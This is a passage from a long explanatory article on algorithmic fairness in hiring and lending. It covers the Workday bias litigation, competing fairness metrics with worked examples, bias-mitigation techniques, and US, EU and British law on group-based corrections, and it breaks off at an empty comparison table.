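The applicants have had more trouble getting evidence. In May 2026 the court held that lawyer–client privilege covers Workday's own bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, a tool that compares a CV with a job posting, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. A company can thus test its model for disparities and keep the results from the people affected, provided it runs the tests through its lawyers. In July the court held that Workday also need not hand over its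 customers' applicant data, since it cannot freely access their accounts.

In September 2026 the applicants asked to turn the lawsuit into a class action on all four grounds. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of them. Workday also says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the disparities.

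Workday also points out that members of the collective describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence because it doesn't cover all applicants. People join a lawsuit like this because employers have rejected them, so they would report rejections from both groups of employers even if the AI made things worse. A proper test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at employers with the features on and at employers with them off. That would require customer data that the court has declined to order Workday to produce.

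No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Lin will hear arguments on the class action and the age collective on 9 March 2027. If she rules for Workday on both, the four named applicants can continue their own claims, but the others would have to sue separately, which few could afford.

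## Writing the rules as mathematical constraints on a model

A company that wants to avoid a lawsuit like Mobley's can limit disparities while it builds its model. This requires a formula for the disadvantage, because a learning algorithm cannot work with an instruction such as "avoid a disparate impact". Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness measures. Most are variations on three, and a model can rarely satisfy all three.

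### The standard measures

Take the earlier example of a model that screens 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, and call applicants qualified if they would do the job well. Demographic parity means that both groups have the same selection rate:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

Demographic parity is the measure closest to disparate impact, since both start by comparing groups' selection rates. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, describe it as a stronger version of the four-fifths rule, which allows some difference between those rates. Demographic parity ignores who is qualified, so an employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully in group A and at random in group B, as long as the selection rates were equal.

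Equalised odds means that the selection rates are equal among the qualified and also among the unqualified:

P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B)

P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds, which requires a model to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate for each protected group. They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. The legal idea behind equalised odds is that equally qualified people should have equal chances. The measure also leaves room for something like a business-necessity defence, because a gap in selection rates that only reflects who is qualified does not violate it.

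Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, means that the people whom the model selects are equally likely to be qualified in both groups:

P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B)

Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, associate this kind of measure with the decision-maker, who wants predictions to be equally reliable across groups. The closest legal equivalent is the validation of a hiring test.

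Now suppose 300 people in A and 140 in B are qualified, and a perfect model selects exactly those people. It satisfies equalised odds and equal predictive value. But its selection rates are 50% and 35%, so it fails demographic parity, and its impact ratio of 0.70 fails the four-fifths rule.

To reach a ratio of 0.8 without changing its selections from A, the employer would have to select 40% of B, or 160 people, 20 of them unqualified. Full demographic parity would require selecting 200 people from B, 60 of them unqualified. If there are only 440 places, the employer could reach 0.8 by selecting 286 people from A and 154 from B, replacing 14 qualified people from A with 14 unqualified people from B.

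This reasoning depends on knowing who is qualified. If the target is the selectors' grading, as at St George's, a program that perfectly copies that grading satisfies equalised odds and equal predictive value, however prejudiced the selectors are. Demographic parity has an advantage in such cases because it does not use the target.

### Why the measures conflict

Equalised odds and equal predictive value also usually conflict with each other when a model makes mistakes, as real models do. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with a short formula. It relates the false-positive rate (FPR), here the share of unqualified people the model selects; the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of qualified people it rejects; the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of selected people who are qualified; and the base rate *p*, the share of the whole group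 who are qualified.

In a group of *n* people, the model selects *pn*(1 − FNR) qualified people and (1 − *p*)*n* × FPR unqualified people. By the definition of PPV, the second number must be (1 − PPV)/PPV times the first. Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*n* gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the base-rate factor in the formula for the false-positive rate differs, so their false-positive rates have to differ too. The main exception is a model that never selects an unqualified person, because its false-positive rate is zero in every group.

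Suppose the employer's model has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 35% |
| Qualified people selected | 240 of 300 | 112 of 140 |
| Unqualified people selected | 60 of 300 | 28 of 260 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 10.8% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |

An unqualified applicant from A is almost twice as likely to be selected as one from B. The employer could remove this difference by selecting 24 more unqualified people from B. The model would then satisfy equalised odds, but only 68% of the people selected from B would be qualified, compared with 80% of those from A.

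The extra mistakes would also raise B's selection rate to 41% and the impact ratio to 0.82, so this model would pass the four-fifths rule, which the perfect model failed. Errors at equal rates in both groups bring the selection rates closer together, so a less accurate model can look better under that rule.

The best-known dispute of this kind is about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Chouldechova found support for both claims in data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. By the formula, even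 a tool with equal predictive values and equal false-negative rates would have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

Comparing the harm done by each kind of mistake can help decide which measure should give way, a choice mathematics cannot settle. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false-positive rates for decisions to detain people, because a false positive there means detaining someone who would not have offended. In hiring or lending, mistakes usually harm qualified applicants whom the model rejects, which is a reason to prefer equal opportunity.

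Error rates also depend on who is in the pool. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's false-positive rate falls when more low-risk people join it, even if the same number of people are wrongly detained. In the hiring example, if another 260 people from B applied with no chance of getting the job and the model rejected them all, B's false-positive rate would halve to 5.4%, even though the model's decisions about the original applicants would not change.

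### Training with a limit on the gap

Once a developer has chosen a measure, training becomes a constrained optimisation problem. For demographic parity, it is:

minimise P(decision ≠ target)

subject to |P(selected | A) − P(selected | B)| ≤ ε

The limit ε is the largest gap the developer will accept, such as 0.05 for five percentage points. Equalised odds needs two such limits, one for qualified people and one for unqualified people. The four-fifths rule can also be written as a constraint, P(selected | B) ≥ 0.8 × P(selected | A), if A has the higher rate. If the developer has perfect information and no fixed number of places, the solution under that rule is the one above, with 160 people selected from B and 20 mistakes.

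Equal predictive value is harder to impose. Agarwal and colleagues' method compares selection rates within fixed sets of people, such as the qualified members of B, but equal predictive value depends on the people the model selects, and that set changes when the model changes.

A developer can enforce a limit in the data before training (pre-processing), in the training objective (in-processing), or in the decisions a finished model produces (post-processing).

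### Repairing the data

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) alter the features so that they no longer reveal a person's group. They do this because the decisions of a model with a large disparity can be used to roughly guess who belongs to which group. In the example, someone could guess "A" for everyone the model selects and "B" for everyone it rejects. This guess is wrong for the 50% of A who are rejected and the 35% of B who are selected. The average error is 42.5%, somewhat better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

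"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" proves that if a model fails the four-fifths rule and selects a share β of the disadvantaged group, then some predictor can identify the group from the features with an average error of at most 1/2 − β/8. For β = 0.35, that is 45.6%. So if the best possible predictor has an average error above 45.6%, no model that uses those features and selects 35% of the disadvantaged group can fail the rule. In practice, a developer can test only the predictors available, and a better one might exist.

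If the features do reveal the group, the repair works as follows:

1. Take one numerical feature, such as a test score, and rank each person within their own group.
2. For each rank, find the score at that rank in every group and take the median. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
3. Give everyone at that rank the new score.
4. Repeat for the other features, then train any model on the repaired data.

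Suppose women average 550 on a test with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 rank equally high within their groups, so the repair gives both 625, the midpoint of their scores. The order within each group stays the same. A developer who fears losing too much accuracy can move each score only part of the way. A half repair would give the woman 687.5 and the man 562.5.

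Feldman and colleagues found that the method reduced performance much more on some datasets than on others. They measured performance as the average of the model's accuracy on the two outcomes. On Adult, the American income survey, a full repair by sex lowered this average from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, a full repair by age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. A partial repair was enough to pass the four-fifths rule on both.

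The method handles only features that have a natural order, so the researchers had to drop the others. It also repairs each feature separately, so it might leave in place a revealing combination, such as the school and leaving year in the Hillside example. To repair a new applicant's data, the employer must know which group the applicant belongs to.

### Changing the training objective

Agarwal and colleagues leave the data alone and make some mistakes more expensive than others. Their "reductions" method turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training runs:

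1. Train a model and measure the gap between the groups.
2. If the gap exceeds the limit, add a cost for selecting anyone from the group with the higher rate, and a discount for selecting anyone from the other group.
3. Retrain with the new costs, measure again and adjust the costs.
4. Stop when further adjustments would bring almost no improvement. The result is a mixture of all the models trained so far, and for each applicant the computer picks one of them at random.

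With two groups, the total penalties and rewards must balance. If selecting someone from A adds a penalty of 0.10, selecting someone from B earns a reward of 0.15, since 600 × 0.10 = 400 × 0.15. The model would normally make the fewest mistakes by selecting everyone with more than a 50% chance of being qualified, but these adjustments raise the best threshold to 55% for A and lower it to 42.5% for B. The method therefore has much the same effect as separate thresholds if the features reveal the group. If they do not, the model can only favour features that are more common in B.

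An advantage over Feldman's repair is that the developer needs to know people's groups only during training. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, a study of American law students and a Dutch census. It matched or beat the older methods in the comparison, and almost all of the methods reduced disparities substantially with little loss of accuracy. The Dutch census was the main exception, with the largest relative rise in errors. But to make the comparison fair, the researchers gave every model the protected characteristic as an input. Their main results therefore show little about how well the method works when the model lacks that input, as is the case for many employers.

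*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, warns that the gap between two groups can be up to twice the limit the developer sets, because the software compares each group with the overall rate. With a limit of five percentage points and two equally large groups, the selection rates could be 49% and 39%, which would narrowly fail the four-fifths rule.

The original method also handles only yes-or-no decisions, and developers typically apply it with one fairness measure at a time, according to *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026), which extends it to decisions with more outcomes. Many real decisions have more than two outcomes. For example, a lender might approve 60% of each group but give most approved applicants in A a low interest rate and most in B a high one. Grazioso and colleagues show how reducing such decisions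 to yes or no can hide a disparity, and recommend comparing how often each group receives each outcome.

The random choice between models is a larger problem for a lender. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, point out that a rejected applicant could reapply until the computer picked a model that approved the loan. Agarwal and colleagues offer a version that avoids the random choice by trying a range of penalties and keeping the single best model. This version performed almost as well as the random one on new data, but the number of combinations to try becomes impractical with more than a few groups.

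### Setting a threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues take a finished model and change only the thresholds. For each group, they calculate the true-positive and false-positive rates at every possible threshold. To satisfy equal opportunity, they pick a threshold for each group so that the same share of qualified people passes in each group. Each possible share gives a different set of thresholds, and they choose the set that gives the decision-maker the smallest loss.

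Equalised odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it requires equal false-positive rates as well as equal true-positive rates. If a score predicts well for group A and poorly for group B, there may be no pair of thresholds that gives both groups the same two rates. The model's users can then deliberately make decisions for A less accurate by selecting some people in a middle range of scores at random. All groups then get decisions about as inaccurate as those for the group where the score works worst.

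The researchers applied this to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with figures for four racial groups. They imagined a lender that makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and compared its profit under various rules with the most it could earn by choosing each group's threshold freely:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
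| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With the same threshold for everyone, Black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white people who would have repaid. Equal opportunity removed that gap and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity did. The percentages are a poor guide to what a real lender would lose, because the researchers counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan.

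Hardt and colleagues argue that the lender should bear this cost because the lender can reduce it. If a score works badly for a small group, a profit-seeking lender with no constraint may not bother to improve it, and creditworthy people in that group lose out. Under equal opportunity, the lender loses money until it collects better data. This argument is weaker for equalised odds, which can also hurt creditworthy applicants and in this case made loans slightly harder for them to get in every group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* objects similarly to equalising false-positive rates among defendants by making predictions less accurate, because the court then detains people who are "simply unlucky" rather than the riskiest.

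Matching error rates across groups does not always require randomness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30% and a score that corresponds to the same probability in both groups. With a threshold of 0.50 for everyone, the false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false-negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 brings its false-positive rate to 26.9% and its false-negative rate to 26.6%, which nearly match the first group's. By Chouldechova's formula, however, the second group's positive predictive value falls from 68.5% to about 54%.

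These measures cannot show why a disparity exists. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two imaginary credit scores. One relies partly on a feature such as the language a person speaks at home, which stands in for race. The other relies on wealth, which differs between racial groups and determines whether people repay. The decisions, outcomes and groups are statistically identical in both cases, so every measure in this section gives the same result for both scores. A court might well treat the first as using a proxy for race and the second as a neutral practice that the lender can justify.

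Separate thresholds also require the lender to know each applicant's group and to treat the groups differently, and whether that is lawful is a separate question. Many companies prefer to look for a single model that has a smaller disparity without separate thresholds.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can search for a model with a smaller disparity because many models can be about equally accurate and still make different decisions, which is called model multiplicity. Two models that are each right about 80% of people can be wrong about different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that a developer who makes some effort can almost certainly find a model with a smaller disparity than the first one they built, though not necessarily the smallest possible.

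The retrained model from the previous section, which selects 46% of A and 41% of B, could be such a case:

| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected from A | 240 of 300 | 228 of 300 |
| Unqualified people selected from A | 60 of 300 | 48 of 300 |
| Qualified people selected from B | 112 of 140 | 124 of 140 |
| Unqualified people selected from B | 28 of 260 | 40 of 260 |
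| Total selected | 352 qualified, 88 unqualified | 352 qualified, 88 unqualified |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The employer gets the same number of qualified people from either model, but whether the retrained model is less discriminatory depends on the measure. It is better by selection rates but worse by equal opportunity, because it rejects 24% of qualified people in group A and 11% in group B, while the original model rejects 20% in both.

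Gillis and colleagues formalize a lender's search for a less discriminatory model as finding the one with the smallest disparity among those whose overall false-positive and false-negative rates are both no higher than the current model's. They constrain both rates, rather than accuracy alone, because the two kinds of error cost the lender different amounts. A lender that offers $1,000 with $200 of interest loses up to $1,000 if the borrower defaults, but only $200 if it refuses someone who would have repaid. A model with the same accuracy but more defaults could therefore ruin the lender.

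Gillis and colleagues' software exhaustively searches linear models, which add up weighted features. It can therefore either find a better model or prove that no linear model would do better on that data. Such a proof could help a lender in court, since an ordinary search may miss a better model, but it does not rule out a better model of another type. On real consumer finance data, they found less discriminatory alternatives for a range of prediction tasks.

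*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) compares different types of model, and variants of each type, on American mortgage data. It finds that fairness measures alone are not enough to choose between models.

Most lenders use simpler methods. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) draws on interviews with 35 people involved in fair-lending work in the United States. Many described looking for a less discriminatory model when their tests found a disparity, but how thoroughly they searched varied widely. Some companies build thousands of candidates and pick the one with the smallest disparity among those that perform within 1–2% of the best. Interviewees blamed part of the variation in testing on the lack of clear guidance from regulators. Since Regulation B was revised in July 2026, lenders outside the mortgage market have had less reason to search.

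A company searching for a less discriminatory model has to decide when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that the company keep the least discriminatory model found so far and stop when the improvement it can expect from training one more is no longer worth the cost. The company could use its calculations as evidence that it had made a reasonable effort, but it would first have to put a value on reducing the disparity, which cannot be derived from the statistics.

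### What limits the search

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine objections that a company might raise, including that accuracy and equality are incompatible. The size and base rate of each group limit which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible. In the hiring example, no model with fewer than 20 mistakes can pass the four-fifths rule, but the original model makes 176, far more than that minimum. Laufer and colleagues prove that a model with a smaller disparity exists in most reasonable settings.

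The difficulty of finding a less discriminatory model is also a weak excuse for a company not to search for one. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding such a model without losing performance is "NP-hard" in general, meaning no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time, but this result concerns the worst cases. In their experiments, generating alternative models at random reduced the disparity on new data in some cases, sometimes with no loss of performance.

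Their strongest objection is that a rule presented as evidence in court can look accurate and fair but be useless to a lender. A claimant's expert who has the lender's training data and a list of later applicants could write a rule that approves exactly the people in the training data who repaid, and everyone on the list. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity among the new applicants, but no lender could use it. A judge would easily spot the problem with this rule, but a flexible machine learning model can memorise its data in a similar way without anyone intending it.

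Developers normally guard against memorisation by testing a model on data they kept aside, but by the time of a lawsuit, both sides may have seen all the data. New data help only to a limited extent, partly because a loan can take years to default. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative would reasonably be expected to work on future applicants. An alternative much more complicated than the original should arouse suspicion.

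A lender can mislead itself or regulators if it trains thousands of models and reports the one with the smallest disparity, because part of the improvement may be luck. Emily Black and colleagues call this "D-hacking". The remedy is to test the chosen model again on data that wasn't used to choose it.

Even good evidence may not settle how much accuracy a company has to give up. Black et al. (2024) discuss the online lender Upstart, which agreed in 2020 to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its lending model for discrimination. The firm found an alternative model with smaller disparities for Black applicants, but when its work ended in 2024, the two still disagreed about whether the alternative performed well enough to use.

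## Whether correcting a model by group is itself discrimination

If a company corrects its model and this moves places from one group to another, the people who lose out can also complain, because the bans on race and sex discrimination protect white people and men too. The company therefore risks a claim of disparate impact or indirect discrimination if it leaves the model alone, and a claim of disparate treatment or direct discrimination if it makes the correction.

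The risk depends largely on how openly the correction uses the protected ground. From least to most openly, a company can:

1. measure the disparities without changing the model;
2. build several models that never see the protected characteristic, and choose one with a small disparity;
3. use the characteristic in training but not in decisions;
4. use the characteristic in decisions, usually by setting a different threshold for each group.

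### American limits on correcting by group

In the 1980s, many American state employment offices gave jobseekers a federal aptitude test and reported their scores as percentiles within their own racial group. Employers saw the same score for a Black and a white jobseeker who had each beaten 70% of their group, even if one had more correct answers. According to the National Academies Press' *Issues in Equity and Law*, the Labor and Justice Departments disagreed about whether this was legal. Congress banned the practice in 1991. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011) forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

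This wording closely fits two techniques from the previous section. Hardt and colleagues' group thresholds are cut-off scores that differ by group, and Feldman and colleagues' repair gives people the same score if they rank equally high within their groups. The law professor Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), points out that a model that only reads CVs might not count as a test. The ban does not apply to lending or housing.

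The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer can do after seeing the results of a promotion exam. New Haven gave its firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant, and 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), as did 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). Only the ten highest scorers were eligible for immediate promotion, and all ten were white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit.

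The Court held that this was disparate treatment. An employer may take a race-based step to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The ratio of Black to white pass rates was 0.54, far below four-fifths, but that did not meet the standard, because the city had no good evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that an equally valid alternative existed. The Court also rejected treating candidates with nearly equal scores as tied, because doing so after seeing the results, to help minority candidates, would have broken the 1991 ban.

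The Court was more permissive about how employers design tests. It said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. It also did not object that the company that wrote the exams had deliberately oversampled minority firefighters when studying what the job involved.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA, 2023), the Court struck down admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that considered race as one factor among many. It objected that the programmes had no end date and goals too vague to measure, and that helping some applicants to a fixed number of places necessarily hurt others. The ruling covers public bodies and organisations that receive federal money, so it does not directly bind most private employers. But Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion that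 Title VII uses essentially the same words as the statute that applied to Harvard.

A fairness constraint has a measurable goal, such as a gap of at most five percentage points between groups. That may not help a public body defend the constraint, because the Court has long treated numerical racial balance as an unconstitutional aim.

### Measuring disparities and choosing a model

Measuring a disparity takes nothing away from anyone, so a rejected applicant would struggle to base a claim on it. British public bodies may even have to measure disparities. *Unequal Uncertainty* describes a 2020 ruling that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, a finding that did not require proof of bias.

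The choice of model affects who is selected. In the earlier hiring example, the employer that switches to the retrained model selects 276 people from group A instead of 300, and 164 from group B instead of 140. An applicant from group A might argue that she lost her place because of her race.

Kim answers that a person who does worse under the corrected model was never entitled to the original one, because there is no single "correct" model to serve as a baseline. Researchers have found that removing one person from the training data can change the decision about somebody else. Kim also sees no discrimination in collecting more data on an under-represented group, deleting biased supervisor ratings or changing the target. One healthcare model, for example, predicted patients' medical costs to identify who needed extra help. Black patients received less care for the same needs, so they were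 sicker than white patients with the same score. Changing the target to chronic conditions greatly reduced the gap, and the new model was still highly predictive.

The opposing reading of SFFA emphasises motive. The Court warned that universities could not do indirectly what the Constitution forbids them to do directly. In July 2025, the Justice Department told federally funded organisations that it is unlawful to choose even neutral criteria in order to favour a racial group. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion likewise treats pressure to improve racial statistics as pressure to discriminate.

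The closest court decision supports Kim. A Virginia school district dropped the entrance exam for a selective high school and reserved places for the best pupils at each middle school, partly to make the intake more diverse. Asian Americans' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024. That refusal sets no precedent, so the Court could still side with the Justice Department in a later case.

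An employer has a weaker legal case if it changes models after scoring the applicants. Kim distinguishes *Ricci* because the firefighters had spent months studying, which people rarely do for a model. But the Court's main objection was that New Haven rejected the results because the highest scorers were white, and an employer that switches models after seeing the scores could face the same objection. Comparing models on past data and applying the chosen one to new applicants would be safer.

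### Using the characteristic only in training

Agarwal and colleagues' method can use the protected characteristic in training and produce a model that does not take it as an input when deployed. Formally, the same formula then applies to every applicant. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) object in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that such a model can still treat people differently through proxies.

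They demonstrate this with invented data in which employers hired purely on experience. Men averaged about 11 years of experience and women about 5, so employers hired far more men. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. The researchers then trained a model to equalise the hiring rates. The model did not take sex as an input, and it scored people higher for having long hair. As a result, some less experienced men with long hair were selected, while some short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience lost their places.

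A test on real data had a similar result. The researchers took records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme and simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. They applied a correction that used sex only in training. Of the 43 people who lost a place as a result, 5 were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a model can favour subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over machine learning, which would put a woman who enters a mostly male subfield at a disadvantage.

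Lipton and colleagues also prove that setting a separate score threshold for each group is the most accurate way to reach a given balance of selection rates. This lets an employer take the highest-scoring people in each group. A model without access to group membership has to infer it from other data, so it selects some lower-scoring people because they resemble the group it is supposed to help.

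The correction that works best technically is therefore the one that American employment law most clearly forbids. Kim considers the legality of training-only corrections uncertain. She expects courts to be more suspicious of a developer who uses a method that automatically removes features until the racial figures match than of one who removes a particular feature and can explain why it was unreliable or unfair.

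### Using the characteristic in decisions

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, compare setting a different threshold for each group to the University of Michigan's old admissions system, which gave applicants from under-represented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale. The Supreme Court struck that system down in 2003. Lowering a threshold by 20 points for one group has the same effect as adding 20 points to its members' scores, so Ho and Xiang expect courts to treat most fairness techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action".

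Some scholars look for a defence in cases about government contracts, where the US Supreme Court has allowed racial preferences that remedy a public body's own past discrimination. If a university could show that its preference for alumni's children had lowered minority applicants' scores by 20 points on average, it might justify a 20-point correction. SFFA v. Harvard left room for remedies of this kind, but only for specific, identified violations of the law. A new company, or one whose model learned bias from somebody else's data, would have little past discrimination of its own to cite.

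Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) considers a similar defence for private employers. According to Kim, Bent thinks an employer's best argument is that its correction is a voluntary affirmative action plan. Title VII has allowed such plans if they address a clear imbalance in the workforce, are temporary and do not unduly harm other workers. SFFA did not overrule the decisions that allow these plans, but an employer relying on those decisions today takes a considerable risk.

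Kim objects that Bent, Ho and Xiang assume too quickly that considering race is discrimination. The law professor Deborah Hellman similarly argues that considering race can make predictions more accurate without adding points for race. Suppose the number of computing courses a person took predicts job performance well for white applicants but poorly for Black applicants, who felt unwelcome in those courses. A model that uses each applicant's race can improve its predictions by weighting the courses less for Black applicants. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted separate risk scores for male and female defendants on grounds of accuracy, though the defendant had not raised an equal protection claim.

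This is the best argument for using a protected characteristic in decisions, but courts may reject it under *SFFA*. If the number of jobs is fixed, better predictions for Black applicants will leave some white applicants without jobs they would otherwise have got. A court could also apply the *Bostock* test by changing only the applicant's race in the data and seeing whether the decision changes. Kim replies that the proper comparison is with the model the designers would have built without considering race, and nobody can say which model that is.

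An express exception used to let lenders consider race or sex in "special purpose credit programmes" to help disadvantaged groups. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's revised Regulation B forbids these programmes from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility, according to the law firm Steptoe. They can use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance only under certain conditions. Steptoe advises lenders to consider criteria such as income or geography instead. But a lender that picks a district because of its residents' race may be using geography as a proxy for race.

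Federal law is much more permissive about corrections for age and disability. The age statute allows employers to favour older workers over younger ones, and the disability statute does not allow claims of discrimination based on not having a disability. The 1991 ban on adjusting scores does not cover age or disability.

### Positive action in the EU

The EU directives allow but do not require Member States to permit positive action, so a private company's freedom to use it varies by country. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) trace the limits of positive action in *The Neutrality Fallacy* through the Court of Justice's cases on women at work.

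In *Kalanke* (1995), a man and a woman were equally qualified for a post as section manager in Bremen. She got the job under a rule that favoured women because they were under-represented at that pay grade. The Court held the rule unlawful because it gave women "absolute and unconditional priority". Two years later, in *Marschall*, it upheld a similar German rule that allowed a man to be chosen for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it ruled against a Swedish policy of appointing a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

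Group thresholds would probably fail these tests, because they operate automatically and can put a lower-scoring candidate ahead of a higher-scoring one. Weerts and colleagues describe a version that might pass, in which an employer treats candidates as equally qualified if their scores differ by no more than 0.05 and gives priority among them to the under-represented sex. Someone with the power to reverse that preference would also have to review each case. Judges may still find it hard to decide whether candidates scoring 0.90 and 0.92 are equally qualified.

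Weerts and colleagues argue that many corrections prevent discrimination, so they are not positive action and need not be justified as such. If recruiters underrated women in the past, a model trained on their decisions gives men an unfair advantage, and removing that advantage restores equal treatment. The Dutch equality body took a similar view of Breeze, a dating app that wanted to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. It advised that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act.

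The argument depends on evidence that the data are biased, and a gap in outcomes is not enough to show this. If half of a gap comes from recruiters' prejudice and half from real differences in experience, equalising the selection rates corrects for more than the prejudice, and the excess may count as positive action. Weerts and colleagues therefore prefer a better target or better data to a general constraint on outcomes.

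### Positive action in Britain

A good motive is no defence to direct discrimination in Britain, as the council in *James* found. Lady Hale, a former president of the UK Supreme Court, wrote that however benign people's motives, "the law admits of no defence". A company that favours a group to correct a disparity therefore needs a statutory exception.

Section 159 of the Equality Act allows positive action in recruitment and promotion. An employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group if that candidate is as qualified as the competing candidate, the preference is proportionate, and the employer has no general policy of favouring the group. A threshold programmed into a model to favour a group looks very much like a general policy.

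Treating a range of scores as a tie is also legally risky. Cheshire Police decided that 127 candidates who had passed its interview were equally qualified, then gave priority to those from under-represented groups. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that the candidates were not equally qualified, so the force had directly discriminated against Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man.

Section 158 covers most other situations, including services and training. It allows proportionate measures to overcome a disadvantage, meet a group's particular needs or increase its participation. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court relied partly on this section to uphold a housing charity's policy of letting its homes to Orthodox Jews. A British lender may be freer to help a disadvantaged group than an American one, though it would have to show that neutral measures were not enough.

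### A British assessment of two corrections

Corrections that ignore group membership can also be unlawful. *Unequal Uncertainty* applies the Equality Act to two ways of handling predictions that a model is unsure about. The system measures uncertainty from the predicted probability *p*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A prediction of 50% is the most uncertain and scores 1. If a lender sets the limit at 0.9, the system intervenes when the predicted chance of repayment is between about 32% and 68%. Under "selective abstention", it hides the prediction and a loan officer decides alone. Under "selective friction", the officer sees the prediction with a yellow warning flag.

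The paper considers direct discrimination unlikely, so the main question is whether the limit causes indirect discrimination. Models tend to be less certain about groups with little training data, so abstention would send more people from those groups to a slower and less consistent process, which the paper regards as a particular disadvantage. With friction, everyone stays in the same process, so a claimant would need evidence that officers react to the flags in ways that harm the group.

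The lender would then have to justify the disadvantage. Reducing wrongful refusals is a legitimate aim, but abstention serves it only if officers decide uncertain cases better than the model would. The paper cites a study of American bail judges in which most judges, when they departed from a model's advice, either did no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged. This is only indirect evidence about loan officers. The lender would also have to explain why it did not choose a less harmful alternative, such as making the model's probabilities more accurate or using friction.

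The paper concludes that friction is legally safer, provided the flags do not lead to biased decisions in practice. It also lists separate uncertainty limits for each group as a possible alternative. However, if manual review counts as a disadvantage, a white applicant sent to it under a stricter limit for white people could claim direct discrimination, which the lender could not justify.

### Which corrections carry the least risk

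| Correction | United States | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
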